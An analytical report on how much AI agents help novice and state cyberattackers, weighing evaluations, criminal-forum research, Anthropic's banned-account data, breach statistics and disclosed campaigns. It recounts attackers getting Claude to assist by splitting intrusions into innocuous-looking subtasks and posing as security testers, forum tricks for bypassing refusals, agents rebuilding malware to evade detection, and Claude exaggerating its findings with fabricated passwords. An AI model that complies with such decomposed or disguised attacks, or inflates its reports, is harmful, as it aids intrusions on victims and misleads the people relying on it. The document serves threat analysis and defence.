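OpenAI classes Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*, a model can qualify by planning and carrying out a whole attack on a tough target from only a high-level goal. That criterion nearly describes an agent whose operator needs no skill. Whether the operator's skill matters in practice then depends mostly on factors the tests leave out.

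One objection is that many tests have become too easy to reveal differences between operators. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that solved twenty challenges from a beginners' security contest in under ten minutes, although the organisers had told the team that language models were not much help. In another contest, a player's agent submitted the winning answer before the player realised that he had won. When agents solve every challenge, a ceiling effect hides any difference between a beginner and a champion.

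The puzzles that AI did not solve are informative. At the contest Insomni'hack, the top team used AI to solve 27 of 30. One of the remaining three involved about eight gigabytes of data, too much for the tools. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required the players to manipulate the organisers in person. Macaulay and colleagues expect human players to keep an advantage where tasks involve physical objects, unfamiliar problems or dealing with people. Stealing model weights can involve all three, through insiders and buildings as well as software. Their claim that models can't do original reasoning has aged less well, since the Astra models did experimental research on Zero Energy a few months later. (Much of the study rests on the researchers' own observations and three interviews.)

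Another objection is that a human expert would do the same work more cheaply, faster and more reliably, as Bowley (2026) calculated in April 2026 from AISI's data on Mythos Preview, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*. That was plausible for a model that failed seven times in ten. It is less plausible after twelve successes in twelve attempts at a median cost of $168, which would pay for less than two hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The comparison also matters mainly to people who are experts or can hire one. A novice has to compare the agent with their own chances of breaking in alone, which may be close to zero.

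The most important omission from the published tests is probably active defenders. AISI notes that its earlier ranges had none, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In a long attack, a small difference in the chance that each action provokes a response matters greatly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intrusion takes 300 actions and each has a 1% chance of making somebody respond. The attacker finishes undisturbed 5% of the time. If an expert can steer the agent so that the chance falls to 0.2% per action, the attacker finishes undisturbed 55% of the time. This advantage disappears on a network that nobody watches, so the published tests would not have measured it.

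There is a little evidence on how much active defence matters. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, when an automated defender closed off connections and changed rules during the attack. Alias Robotics develops such tools, so these results need independent confirmation. They also don't show whether an expert operator would have done better than a novice against the automated defender. RAND has called for evaluations with active defenders, but warns that they are expensive and that the results will depend on how good the defenders are. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Haigh said Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

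An expert may also make better choices, knowing which companies can pay, which stolen files are valuable, and when an agent has falsely reported success. This judgment matters more as the technical work gets easier, because an agent can spend as much time on a worthless target as on a valuable one. It is unclear how long the advantage will last, since novices can also ask a model for advice about targets.

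Nobody seems to have published a trial in which novices and experts direct the same agent against the same network. Hack The Box's comparison of teams with agents comes closest, but it ranked teams by results that the agents had helped to produce. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. Its engineers and security staff spent two weeks using frontier models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors. They found several real ones, but no beginners did the same search.

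A trial could settle the question by having people defend the network and counting the intrusions in which data left it unnoticed. AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges and to start models both outside and inside the next version of Zero Energy, but neither change would involve operators of different skill.

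## What have criminals and novices gained in practice?

An agent that can break into a company doesn't help criminals who never try it, and it adds little for those who can already buy something that works. Tests like RAND's and AISI's can't show how common either situation is. The best evidence comes from criminals' forum posts to one another and from what AI companies see before they close criminals' accounts. These two sources seem to conflict on novices.

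### What criminals write to one another

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, studied the forums using CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program to an AI and using the result without paying much attention to the code). They kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

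Two of the researchers read 3,203 of these threads closely. They chose 300 at random across periods and forums, 300 to cover the range of topics, and 2,603 because a language model had marked them as about vibe coding. One of the two also read more than 20,000 other discussions. The random threads mattered because the ones the model picked gave a misleading impression on their own. Vibe coding was a small part of what forum members did with AI.

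The researchers also asked the model to find threads in which people said AI had helped them past a barrier. This would have roughly counted the cases that the ceiling reading predicts. The model marked 106 threads, about one in a thousand, but its labels for particular kinds of thread were nearly always wrong, so the researchers discarded the count. Their conclusions about skill therefore depend on their own reading of the threads.

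That reading suggests coding assistants mainly helped people who could already program. Experienced members used chatbots instead of searching the web for error messages, mostly for ordinary programming and often for their day jobs. They saved time but had to use some of it to check the code. Several members warned that beginners who don't understand the code can't tell which part has broken, or even ask the AI to fix it. When one member posted a tutorial on disguising malware with a model's help, a more experienced one joked that security analysts would need to work only an hour a day if malware were disguised this way.

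Some sellers offered "Dark AI" models supposedly retrained for crime, such as WormGPT, the best known. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access but no significant evidence that beginners had used these models successfully. People who claimed to have developed one of the models wrote that it was only an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could reproduce. Britain's NCSC was right to expect a market in criminal AI services, but customers on these forums seem to have gained little from it.

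Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two imagined futures, meant as upper and lower bounds. In the upper one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person can buy software in which AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang, and collect the income. In the lower one, "vibercrime", chatbots help with code and routine administration. More beginners sell fragile products they don't understand, and experienced criminals work somewhat faster, but the business stays much the same.

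The upper bound is a strong form of the ceiling reading, at least for the buyer, since a skilled person would still have to build the package. The lower bound includes a weak form of both readings. The researchers saw traces of each in forum activity. But the evidence on novices fell short of even the lower bound, because AI had not significantly reduced the skill a beginner needs.

### Why ready-made tools leave novices little to gain

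Most cybercrime already relies on other people's code. Criminals have specialised since the 2000s, and a beginner can rent an attack, buy access to a hacked network or download old malware for free. AI gives him uplift only if it improves on these options. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that downloaded malware infects 3 of every 100 machines he tries, and malware that an AI writes for him also infects 3. He can now produce malware, which he couldn't do before, but his uplift is zero.

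A lack of technical skill also rarely held these businesses back. Hughes and colleagues argue that the harder part is the dull work of running servers, dealing with customers, getting the money out and avoiding detection. They saw AI make the most difference in schemes that had long been automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance fraud. Even in these schemes, returns often fell with success. Selling AI-written e-books, a common scheme, might earn a few hundred dollars a week, and some romance fraudsters complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

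Safeguards also hindered forum members, who complained from late 2024 that tricks for getting round a commercial model's refusals worked for only a few days or a week. Many turned to open models, which were slower and less capable and needed expensive hardware. Many beginners also wanted the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, so an AI tutor was a poor substitute for a forum.

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026, bringing the sample to 175,290 threads, and read 575 more threads. Vibe coding was common on the forums by then, but the researchers still judged that only people who already had skills used it effectively. If the two samples are comparable, members started about 11,000 threads a month that matched the search words in the first seven months after December 2025, four times the earlier rate. Changes in which forums the archive covers could explain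 some of the increase. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that the study passed peer review for a workshop in June 2026, so the reviewers can't have seen all of the later data.

CrimeBB covers only forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, and successful criminals may keep quiet about what works. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful methods normally turn into products and tutorials, and they found hardly any. This is a good argument about malware or custom models, which somebody can sell, but it is weaker for an agent like Claude Code, which anyone can get from its maker. When forum members asked for simple bots that could browse like a person, they were usually told to use the commercial agents, so no market for such bots developed.

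### The accounts that Anthropic banned

An AI company can see what people ask its models to do, even if those people never talk about it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave them 13,873 observations.

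| What the account holder used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a hacked machine | 55.9% |
| Moving to other machines in the network | 6.5% |

Most people used AI to prepare attacks, and only 54 accounts used it to move through a network. A program that copies files from whatever machine it infects would probably count in the fourth row even if nobody ran it, so that row doesn't mean that over half of the accounts had broken into something.

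Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm was done or possible. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that less sophisticated people can now have AI carry out work inside a hacked network that used to require technical knowledge. As evidence, it reports that the least skilled people in the data used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20.

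This is the largest body of evidence that AI has made weak attackers more capable, but it can support only a small part of that conclusion, even though the comparison seems striking.

The 16 and the 20 count only the techniques for which people used Claude. A skilled attacker who already has good tools for half of his operation has no reason to ask for help with that half, so the count may understate his abilities far more than a beginner's. Two people with similar counts may therefore have very different skills.

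The way Anthropic chose the accounts could also narrow the measured gap. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue. As an invented example, suppose that 80 of every 100 unskilled people ask for help with 4 techniques, get nowhere and give up, while the other 20 persist and ask about 16. If only the persistent ones leave enough detail, the average in the data is 16, although the true average is 6.4. The data also exclude skilled attackers who hid their purpose well enough to avoid a ban, and nobody knows how many there are.

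Asking about a technique is also different from succeeding with it. Guru and colleagues say their scores don't predict whether an attack will work. They summed the three components so that an account would still score if, for example, it had built malware but had no known victim. That makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it makes the score a poor measure of what attackers achieved.

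Anthropic did all the rating, including the rating of each person's skill, from the same activity it was trying to explain. Guru and colleagues tested whether skill was driving the results by removing it from the score. Skill correlated with the rest of the score at only 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation, and the six most dangerous accounts kept the same order without it. Anthropic's ratings of skill are therefore only weakly related to its ratings of danger, but this test still relies on Anthropic's own judgement of both.

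The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% is hard to interpret because the techniques changed much less than the scores did. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, while use of AI to find valid accounts inside a network rose by only 8.9% and its use for phishing fell by only 8.6%. Much of the rise in the scores may therefore reflect something else, such as models doing more of the work per request or Anthropic's investigators learning to find more serious cases. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

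A threshold can also make a modest change look large. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), raising everybody's score by about 6 points would move the share above the line from 33.5% to 56.1%.

Finally, the data include no attackers working without AI, so they can't show whether 16 techniques is more than an unskilled person would otherwise have tried. A beginner with an ordinary toolkit can also attempt many techniques, because one piece of ready-made malware may hide itself, steal passwords and send them out. Anthropic itself calls its findings only "consistent with" AI raising the threat that attackers pose.

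People whom Anthropic considered unskilled asked for help with many stages of an attack, so they were at least trying to do what the ceiling reading predicts. The few who used AI to move through networks had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues report that low- and mid-skilled people increasingly used models during live operations. A state-sponsored group that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 scored 100 with only 30 techniques, which is further evidence that counting techniques does not measure danger.

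### What individual criminals did

Case reports have the opposite strengths. They describe few people but include victims, and sometimes what the attacker could do alone.

The best-known case is in Anthropic's August 2025 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Claude Code looked for weak systems, collected passwords and got into networks. It also helped choose which files to take and used the victims' financial records to decide how much to demand. Anthropic judged that an operation like this would otherwise have needed a team.

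The criminal in this case probably knew how an intrusion works, because he had given Claude Code a file of standing instructions that set out his preferred methods. If so, he mainly gained the labour of several colleagues. That fits the multiplier reading, although he was a lone criminal and not a state team. The case is nevertheless often cited as an example of AI making a novice dangerous.

The same report describes a better example of the ceiling reading, a ransomware seller based in Britain. Anthropic concluded that he could not have built or repaired the essential parts of his product, such as the encryption, without Claude. He sold it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. He clearly did something with AI that he couldn't do alone, but what this added to crime is less clear, since old ransomware code is freely available and his customers could have bought from somebody else.

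*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (Amazon, February 2026) describes a case in which somebody with little skill did attack victims directly. A Russian-speaking person or small group, apparently after money, got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker got in through management pages that the owners had left open to the internet with weak passwords, not through a flaw in the firewalls, and used commercial AI services to help plan the campaign and write its tools.

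Amazon considered the attacker's own technical ability limited. The attacker took over the central directory of user accounts in several organisations, but mostly failed when trying anything beyond the simplest routes. When a victim had installed its updates or closed off its systems, the attacker moved on to an easier target.

Without AI, this person could probably have guessed a few weak passwords, since RAND's experts thought that attackers of any ability can exploit a careless victim. Trying thousands of devices around the world, and having tools ready for whatever networks lay behind them, would have taken more people or more skill. AI therefore let the attacker try far more targets and gave them some ability to work inside poorly protected networks, but they remained weak and gained almost nothing against well-run ones.

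All three cases became public because they were unusual enough for a company to write about. Nobody has published how many similar people tried and failed.

### What breach statistics add

Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* gives some idea of how common different kinds of attack are. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 incidents and over 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they predate the agents that did so well in 2026.

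Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an exploited software flaw. For the first time in the report's 19 years, this was more common than entry with stolen passwords, which accounted for 13% of breaches according to Underhill's *2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026). Verizon says that AI is helping attackers use known flaws within hours instead of months. This seems to fit a 2025 prediction by NCSC analysts that AI would help in this way.

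But the 31% covers all exploitation of flaws, with or without AI. ThaiCERT misread it in a headline that attributes AI assistance to 31% of breaches. Underhill also reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on the list that Verizon checked, and attackers can exploit an unfixed flaw without AI.

The ransomware figures also have more than one possible explanation. According to Current Analysis' *Verizon DBIR* (2026), ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, about four points more than a year earlier. Only 31% of victims paid, and the median payment fell by more than $10,000 to $139,875. Payments would fall if cheaper attacks were drawing criminals towards smaller companies, as Murphy and Stone's argument implies, but they would also fall if companies had better backups and refused to pay large sums. Multiplying the share of victims who paid by the median payment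 gives a crude value of about $43,000 per ransomware breach, which is a strong incentive for anyone whose agent costs tens of dollars to run.

Verizon also worked with Anthropic on data about attackers who used Claude. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that the typical attacker sought AI help with 15 techniques, and some with 40 or 50. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by the security blogger jcmunera (2026), counts 793 attackers and reports that Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risk. If the larger set of 832 accounts is similar, nearly all of its accounts rated "medium or higher" were medium.

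Most of these people were asking for something that already existed. The median technique in the data was used by 55 known examples of malware, according to jcmunera. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved uncommon techniques, and phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted ways of getting in, as theCUBE Research notes. This closely matches Hughes and colleagues' account of a trade that relies on ready-made material. These figures don't show who was asking, because someone who has never attacked anyone would also start with common techniques.

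Verizon's report, which CGTN (2026) quotes, describes AI's main effect as "currently operational", meaning that it automates and scales techniques that defenders can already detect. Verizon adds that this judgement may already be out of date. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that investigates breaches for its customers, similarly describes AI in its *Incident Response Report* (2026) as a "massive friction reducer" but not an "easy button". Vendors benefit when customers worry about faster attackers, so the claim that AI is not an "easy button" is more credible than the claim that it greatly reduces friction.

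This evidence does not show what share of breaches involved AI. If each of the 793 attackers had caused exactly one of the 22,000 breaches in Verizon's data, they would account for under 4%. If each had been as busy as the extortionist with 17 victims, they would account for about 60%. Neither assumption is realistic, and users of other companies' models would add to both figures. A better estimate would require matching banned accounts to recorded breaches, which nobody seems to have done.

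### Why the forums and the bans disagree

The forum study and the ban data disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different people. Suppose there are 100,000 novices on the forums and one in 200 does well with an agent. Someone who reads several thousand threads would come across a few of the successes at most and would reasonably conclude that novices gain little. The 500 who succeeded could still fill most of a company's list of banned accounts. Both would be right, and 500 newly capable criminals could do considerable damage. (The numbers are invented, and the real proportion is what one would like to know.)

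The two sources also record different events, since Hughes and colleagues looked for people who said AI had worked for them, while Guru and colleagues counted what people asked for. A beginner who asks Claude for help with 16 techniques and ends up with nothing that runs would be a risky account in Anthropic's data and a disappointed member on a forum.

Timing probably explains some of the rest. Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of using agents to run criminal businesses up to December 2025, yet 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's data had misused Claude Code. Among the people Anthropic caught, use was well ahead of forum discussion. The later sample partly addresses the timing problem because it covers the first half of 2026, when agents of the kind RAND tested were already on sale. If such agents had quickly turned many beginners into competent hackers, some sign of it should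 have appeared on the forums by July, but the researchers saw none. Still, six months is a short time for a habit to spread, and the researchers describe adoption among cybercriminals as slow and full of failed experiments.

Each source has a bias that is hard to measure. Forums leave out criminals who succeed quietly. Ban data leave out those who use open models or other companies' products, and those who disguise their requests well. If skilled people are better at hiding, the ban data overrepresent unskilled ones and make AI-assisted crime look more like a novice's activity than it is.

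Hughes and colleagues find that AI helps people who are already skilled, but this is not evidence that AI multiplies strong professional teams, because the study explicitly excludes serious organised crime and states. "Skilled" here means able to program and having some experience on a public forum. On RAND's scale, most such people would probably run operations in the lowest two classes. The study is fairly good evidence that complete beginners gained little before mid-2026, and that people one or two steps above them gained something.

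AI could also increase the number of skilled criminals without improving anyone's skills. Forum members increasingly worried about losing their legitimate programming jobs to AI, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and hacking. Attacks would then become more frequent and more competent, and an investigator who looked only at breach figures could easily mistake these developers for novices trained by AI.

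## What have state teams gained in practice?

State hacking teams don't discuss their methods on public forums, so the evidence about them comes mostly from companies that sell AI models or investigate break-ins. The most detailed case is the largely automated intrusion that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

### The campaign Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

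The group had built software that connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools. It split each intrusion into small technical tasks, so that each looked legitimate on its own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude they worked for real security firms and were testing defences. This worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

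People kept a few decisions for themselves:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Entered the target and persuaded Claude to help |
| Getting in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, then explored the network (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to sensitive systems |
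| Taking data | Searched a database, copied its contents and sorted them by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the volume and pace of the requests, which peaked at several per second. The share of labour it saved could be much smaller, because an agent may issue hundreds of commands where an expert would need ten. The same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations only if Claude had saved 80–90% of their labour.

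Claude also frequently exaggerated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. This checking greatly reduces the gain from AI when little other human work remains. If AI cuts the human work in an operation from 100 hours to 10, a team can run ten times as many operations. If checking false results takes another 10 hours, it can run only five times as many. A novice would probably have been worse at checking, so skill still mattered.

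Nobody knows how the group would have done without AI. Five successes out of 30 would be a rate of 17%, and a state team working by hand might do better or worse. Anthropic notes that the software reached a scale usually associated with state campaigns, but this is weak evidence that AI made the group more capable, because Anthropic believes the group was running a state campaign.

The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools and developed little malware of its own. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this. That prediction supports the view that AI makes weak attackers capable, but it is based on a campaign by a group Anthropic calls well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The group also seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, which a lone criminal with the same software couldn't do.

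### What critics said

According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. Beaumont also said the techniques were all off the shelf. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes another critic who found no hint of how Anthropic had identified the attackers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an American senator who had raised the alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes others' doubts about the degree of autonomy.

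The complaint about missing evidence is the most serious, because outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for the Chinese government's involvement, the number of victims and Claude's share of the work. LeCun's suspicion about motives is harder to weigh, because Meta competes with Anthropic, and Anthropic's account included unflattering admissions that attackers had fooled its model and that the model made things up.

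Beaumont said the group's techniques were familiar, and Anthropic said much the same. This counts against the idea that the group gained new abilities. If it gained anything by using ordinary tools on 30 targets at once, it gained speed and scale.

### A Russian group that rebuilt its tools

Outsiders can check more of the evidence about a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic described the group in its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, and published technical indicators for the report. Its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The attackers took over companies that run hotel wifi and redirected guests to pages that tried to install malware on their devices.

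The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, defence bodies and drone manufacturers. It stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it, which revealed the drone's parts, its suppliers and an unannounced product.

AI assisted at every stage, most notably in maintaining the group's malware. Agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the malware. When one had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. People intervened mainly to refine the instructions for these workflows, though a person still made each targeting decision.

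Evading detection is an old practice, but the time it takes determines how often a team can work. In an invented example, a malicious program lasts 10 days before defenders recognise it and takes 20 days to rebuild by hand, so the team has a usable program a third of the time. If AI agents rebuild it in one day, the team has one about 90% of the time and can work almost three times as much, without any new method. Anthropic says attackers can "at least in theory" now get round detections faster than defenders can produce them. This advantage would be smaller against defenders who look for suspicious behaviour as well as known programs.

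Anthropic argues that state teams now differ from criminals mainly in intent. Its report describes a lone French-speaking hacktivist who got into at least 14 of 42 targets, a higher rate than GTG-1002's handful out of about 30. But the hacktivist attacked political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, while GTG-1002 attacked large technology companies and governments. We can't learn much from comparing the rates without knowing how well each victim defended itself. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical.

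### What Google has seen

Google can observe state groups through their use of its Gemini models and through Mandiant, a company it owns that investigates break-ins. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only to save time, and that some had deployed malware that uses AI to alter its behaviour while it runs. Joyce, a vice-president of the same organisation, was more cautious in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, writing that attackers were "experimenting" with such malware. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again emphasised productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware.

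The May 2026 edition has the most detail on individual groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that Chinese and North Korean groups were particularly interested in using AI to find and exploit software flaws. APT45, a North Korean group, used thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published vulnerabilities and test exploit code. Google judged that the resulting arsenal would be "impractical to manage without AI assistance".

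Some attackers had also experimented with a public collection of more than 85,000 vulnerability reports from a Chinese website, packaged as an add-on for Claude Code. The collection steers a model towards flaws it might otherwise miss. It was free to download, and attackers could use it without training a model, whereas the NCSC had expected the need for good data to favour a few capable states.

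As of September 2026, Google's analysts had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site. But they had seen a suspected Chinese espionage group use Gemini to design software to automate the early steps of an intrusion. Cybersecurity Dive describes a China-linked group, with a history of targeting governments, that had built an AI-assisted tool for breaking into systems and working inside them.

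Two months later Google announced the first fully automated AI cyberattack, but the attackers were not an identified state team. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that their tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. The software, called exploit_agent, compared programs before and after a security update to work out which flaw had been fixed, then attacked systems without the update. According to Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats*, Google found the software on a server that its operators had left exposed, and they seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google had seen suspected espionage groups only experimenting with their own attack frameworks.

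State spies may have a good reason to lag behind criminals in automation. An extortionist can tolerate being noticed once he has the data, but a team that wants to read a ministry's email for two years has to stay hidden. Giving up stealth for full automation therefore makes less sense for many state operations than for crime. Alternatively, state teams may automate just as much and hide it better.

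Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that a North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, altered the settings of Claude Code on victims' computers so that starting the program downloaded a backdoor. The group benefited from its victims' use of AI, which is a new weakness for defenders but not a case of AI making the attacker more capable.

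### Hours, operations and new abilities

AI could help a state team spend fewer hours on each operation, run more operations at once, or do something it could not do before. The public cases support some of these gains much more strongly than others.

| Group | Country | What AI did | Gain that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT27 | China | Sped up work on software for managing a network of relay devices, which probably hides where attacks come from | Hours saved |
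| Unnamed groups | Russia (suspected) | Wrote useless filler code to disguise malware aimed at Ukraine | Hours saved |
| GTG-20006 | Russia | Rebuilt malware after detection, ran phishing, sorted stolen data | Hours saved, probably more operations |
| Unnamed group | China (suspected) | Scanned a Japanese technology company and a security platform and checked them for flaws | Hours saved, possibly more operations |
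| GTG-1002 | China | Did most of the technical work against about 30 targets | Hours saved, probably more operations |
| APT45 | North Korea | Tested exploits for known flaws in bulk | A larger arsenal than its staff could otherwise manage |

Time saved is the best supported gain, although neither Anthropic nor Google has published measurements of the same team's work with and without AI. In one of the Russian programs, the filler code checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. Writing that by hand would have been tedious, but any state team could have done it without a language model.

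The evidence that AI lets state teams run more operations is indirect. GTG-1002 worked on several targets in parallel, but RAND's description of a standard state operation allows for 100 people, and a team that size can also attack 30 organisations without AI. To show that AI increased the number of operations, we would need to know the size of GTG-1002's team or how many targets it attacked in earlier years. A team can also use the hours it saves for other purposes, such as preparing each attack more carefully or reducing its staff.

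APT45's arsenal is the closest of these cases to a new ability, but the work was "impractical" rather than impossible, since a big enough staff could have tested the same exploits. When AI saves enough time, though, it becomes hard to distinguish doing something faster from doing it for the first time. If a team steals ten million messages and an analyst reads 200 an hour, reading them all would take 50,000 hours, or 25 analysts working for a year, so nobody does it. A model that reads them in a weekend is only faster than an analyst, but the team learns things it otherwise never would have.

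Claude did a smaller version of this job for GTG-1002 when it sorted stolen files by value. For GTG-20006, AI helped extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of data. The sceptical Lawfare article is probably still right that no state group has publicly been shown to use AI to achieve a previously impossible result. But that standard excludes the ten million messages, since a government with enough clerks could always have read them without AI.

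States also employ people who are not elite hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea. AI may help workers in such a scheme much as it helps novices, since it can help them pass for qualified staff, and their government would collect the benefit. A state can therefore gain from AI both by making its less skilled workers more capable and by multiplying what its strong hackers can do.

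### Have states used zero-days found by AI?

OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Attack Code Used by State-Backed Hackers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, wrongly attributes the code to state-backed groups from North Korea, China and Russia. Google's own May 2026 report attributes it to criminals, who had planned to use it against many victims at once. The report separately describes the state groups as interested in using AI to find flaws, and the database entry apparently merged the two findings.

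The flaw the criminals planned to exploit let an attacker who already had a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. Google has high confidence that AI helped find the flaw and write the attack code. Its published reasons include the code's textbook style, many explanatory comments and invented severity score. These are good evidence that AI helped write the code but weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that language models are good at noticing this type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Google's warning to the software's maker may have prevented the attack.

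The strongest candidate for a state team that has gained from AI is a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Its members ran AI agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network appliances. The agents suggested possible flaws, wrote exploits, tested them on lab copies of the software and revised them until they worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

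The link to the Chinese government is circumstantial. The group collected military and government material that matched the state's intelligence priorities, and it scanned the networks of foreign governments. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job at a Chinese security company. The group also attacked more than a dozen companies in China, and Anthropic says that all of the group's hands-on break-ins were against Chinese victims. That would be odd for a foreign intelligence team. Contractors, students building a portfolio, or a group with several customers would fit the evidence about as well as a state team.

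Anthropic also doesn't say that the group used the new flaws it found against anyone. The company observed attempts to break into government-owned appliances of the same kinds that the group had been researching, but those attempts could have relied on known flaws. There seems to be no public case of a firmly identified state team attacking a real target with a zero-day that AI found.

If the members of GTG-10007 were students working for themselves, their research is better evidence for the ceiling reading than for any claim about states. The French-speaking hacktivist is a similar case. The hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and it worked on at least four victims. The best-documented AI-assisted zero-days therefore come from people with no established government backing.

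### What the public evidence leaves out

This pattern could easily be an effect of who gets caught. Google recognised the criminals' code by its clumsy comments, which a careful team would have deleted. When investigators find a zero-day in use, they can study what it does but usually can't tell whether a person or a model discovered it.

States can also avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers, and the hardware for a large open model is a minor cost for an intelligence agency. An agency could also train a model on its own attack code and keep the model offline.

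The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of real ones. Suppose the public knows of six state operations that used AI. If every state team used a monitored commercial model and the companies caught half of them, there were 12 operations. If only one team in ten used such a model and the companies caught one in ten of those, there were 600. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that one can now assume all attackers use AI in some capacity. That is an expert's judgement about how common AI use is, and it doesn't indicate how much each attacker has gained.

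GTG-1002's choice of Claude suggests that the blind spot has limits. A capable state group accepted the risk of exposure, presumably because a commercial model was better than what it could run itself. As long as the best closed models stay well ahead, some state teams will keep using them, and companies will catch some of those teams. However, criminals and the hacktivist in Anthropic's September report ran their attacks on stolen access keys, which makes the activity appear to come from the keys' legitimate owners. States could do the same.

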